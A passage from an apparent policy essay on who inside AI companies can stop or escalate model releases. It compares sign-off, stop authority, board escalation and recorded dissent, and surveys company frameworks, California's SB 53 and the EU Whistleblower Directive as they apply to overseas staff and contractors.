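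The result also depends on all ten offices looking for the same thing. If Hyderabad tests for fraud in Hindi and Nairobi tests medical advice in Swahili, each may stop a release over a flaw that no other office would catch. A company can let each office block a release only over the questions it knows best, and only in its own region if the flaw is local. If a model recommends a wrong dose in Swahili, that is a reason to hold back the Swahili product, but perhaps not the English one.

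| Power | Delay | Cost of false alarms | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional sign-off | Every release waits for every office | High, and rises with each office | Silence blocks the release, but headquarters can hurry or replace whoever signs |
| Stop authority | Only when somebody uses it | High if the stop is open-ended, low if it ends with a rerun | Weak if the holder fears the consequences of using it |
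| Escalation to the board | Days or weeks, depending on when directors can meet | Mostly directors' time | Good if directors hear the objector directly |
| Recorded dissent | None | Almost none | Hard to suppress if the author controls the text, easy to ignore |

The last column is mostly judgment. Evidence from NASA suggests that formal power is little use to people who think using it is pointless. One interviewee in the Starliner inquiry recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother?" A sign-off can also fail because somebody skips it, as when Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

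Recording dissent takes so little effort that a company has no good reason not to do it, even if it seems weak next to the other options. It also makes those options work better. A director who receives an escalated dispute can read what the Hyderabad team wrote before the launch, and an auditor can later count how often the dissenters were right. Without a written record, the company would have to rely on the memories of the people who won the argument.

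### The case for deciding centrally

There are good arguments for leaving the decision with one body at headquarters. If every office applies its own standard, one may judge a model too dangerous and another may approve it, only because different people were on duty. The safety panel's principles for NASA's technical authority include applying standards consistently across programmes, which would be hard for separate regional authorities.

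A central body can also see the whole system. O'Connor and Scolese were right to worry about the foam, but their objection to the launch would have been much stronger if the crew could not have waited on the space station for a rescue shuttle. Griffin could consider the foam risk together with that rescue plan. The release staff in San Francisco may likewise know about a filter, a staged launch or an older model with a worse version of the same flaw, none of which appears in the Hindi transcripts.

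If five offices must all sign off on a release, each may sign because it expects the other four to catch any problem, and afterwards nobody is clearly to blame. The Starliner inquiry partly concerns people not knowing who would decide.

These arguments support having a single decision-maker, but they don't support giving the decision to whoever is responsible for the launch date, or letting that person choose which objections to hear. NASA's technical authority is also centralised, and the Columbia board cared that it sat outside the shuttle programme. A company can keep one decision-maker in San Francisco and still let its Hyderabad team pause a release briefly, take objections to the company's board and record a dissent in the release file. Toyota did something similar after its recalls, when it brought North American executives into decisions about North American cars.

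The case for central authority is weakest on matters that only the distant office understands, such as whether a Hindi phrase is a threat.

### What AI companies provide

AI companies mostly make release decisions centrally, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules give an office outside headquarters the power to approve or stop a release. Even the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, who have legal duties, have no stated power to hold back a model. Google's description of its Launch Review forum does not specify how a tester elsewhere in the company would bring an objection to it.

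OpenAI and Anthropic both have some form of escalation, since their boards have a say in some releases. But that power belongs to the directors, and a researcher in London can't use it to force a review.

Anthropic comes closer to the Annex 13 rule on recorded dissent, because its directors receive the internal feedback on draft risk reports. But a tester in Nairobi who works for a contractor probably lacks the clearance to read the draft. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework invites any employee to raise concerns about breaches of the policy. It doesn't specify whether "employee" includes a subsidiary's staff, and on an ordinary reading it excludes contractors. A channel for reporting breaches also doesn't help someone who thinks the company followed its policy but made the wrong decision.

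The publicly known terms of Apollo Research's agreement to embed evaluators at OpenAI cover access and publication, not any power to stop a release. Apollo can therefore do roughly what the NTSB did in 2022, after the fact and within agreed limits. An evaluator who works in the San Francisco office may also learn a lot about what people there think but very little about Hyderabad, unless someone tells staff in Hyderabad how to contact the evaluator.

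In September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. The accord, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police", covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The committee could be a good place for a team outside headquarters to take a dispute, if the company tells the team that it may. But the accord is voluntary, so it gives an employee in London or a contractor in Nairobi no enforceable right.

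### What the law protects

The law mostly protects people who report a danger and does not give them a say in the decision to release a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against a *covered employee* who reports certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

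The protection covers only breaches of the law itself and specific and substantial dangers arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A model that recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol to one Swahili-speaking parent at a time would be hard to fit into either category.

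It also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition doesn't mention contractors, so the staff of a testing firm in Nairobi are probably outside it. The text doesn't specify where an employee has to work, or whether a foreign subsidiary's employee counts as the developer's. The law does count affiliates' revenue when determining whether a developer is large, but that doesn't make their staff its employees. California's courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state unless the legislature says otherwise, which would count against a tester in London.

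The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects workers, the self-employed, volunteers and trainees, along with anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has extended the directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

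The staff of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and of its contractors in Ireland, are therefore in a fairly strong position. The position of people outside the EU is less certain. The directive's list of protected people doesn't restrict where they work, but it doesn't expressly include a tester who works for a Kenyan supplier in Nairobi. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so the answer may differ between Ireland and France. Even if an Irish court agreed to protect the Kenyan tester, it could do little about a Kenyan employer who had already dismissed them. Britain has left the EU, so the London staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely on British whistleblowing law instead.

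The directive also protects reports of breaches, but a safety judgment often doesn't involve one. If the Hyderabad team thinks a 12% chance of a serious flaw is too high, and no rule sets a lower limit, the team would be reporting a disagreement rather than a breach.

A company can fill most of these gaps by contract, without waiting for a court to decide who counts as an employee. It can promise the testing firm that it won't end the contract because of a finding made in good faith, and require the firm to promise its staff the same. It can also open its dissent procedure to the testers, as the American nuclear regulator does. The testers would still have to rely on the company to keep its word, and few of them could afford to sue it in San Francisco.
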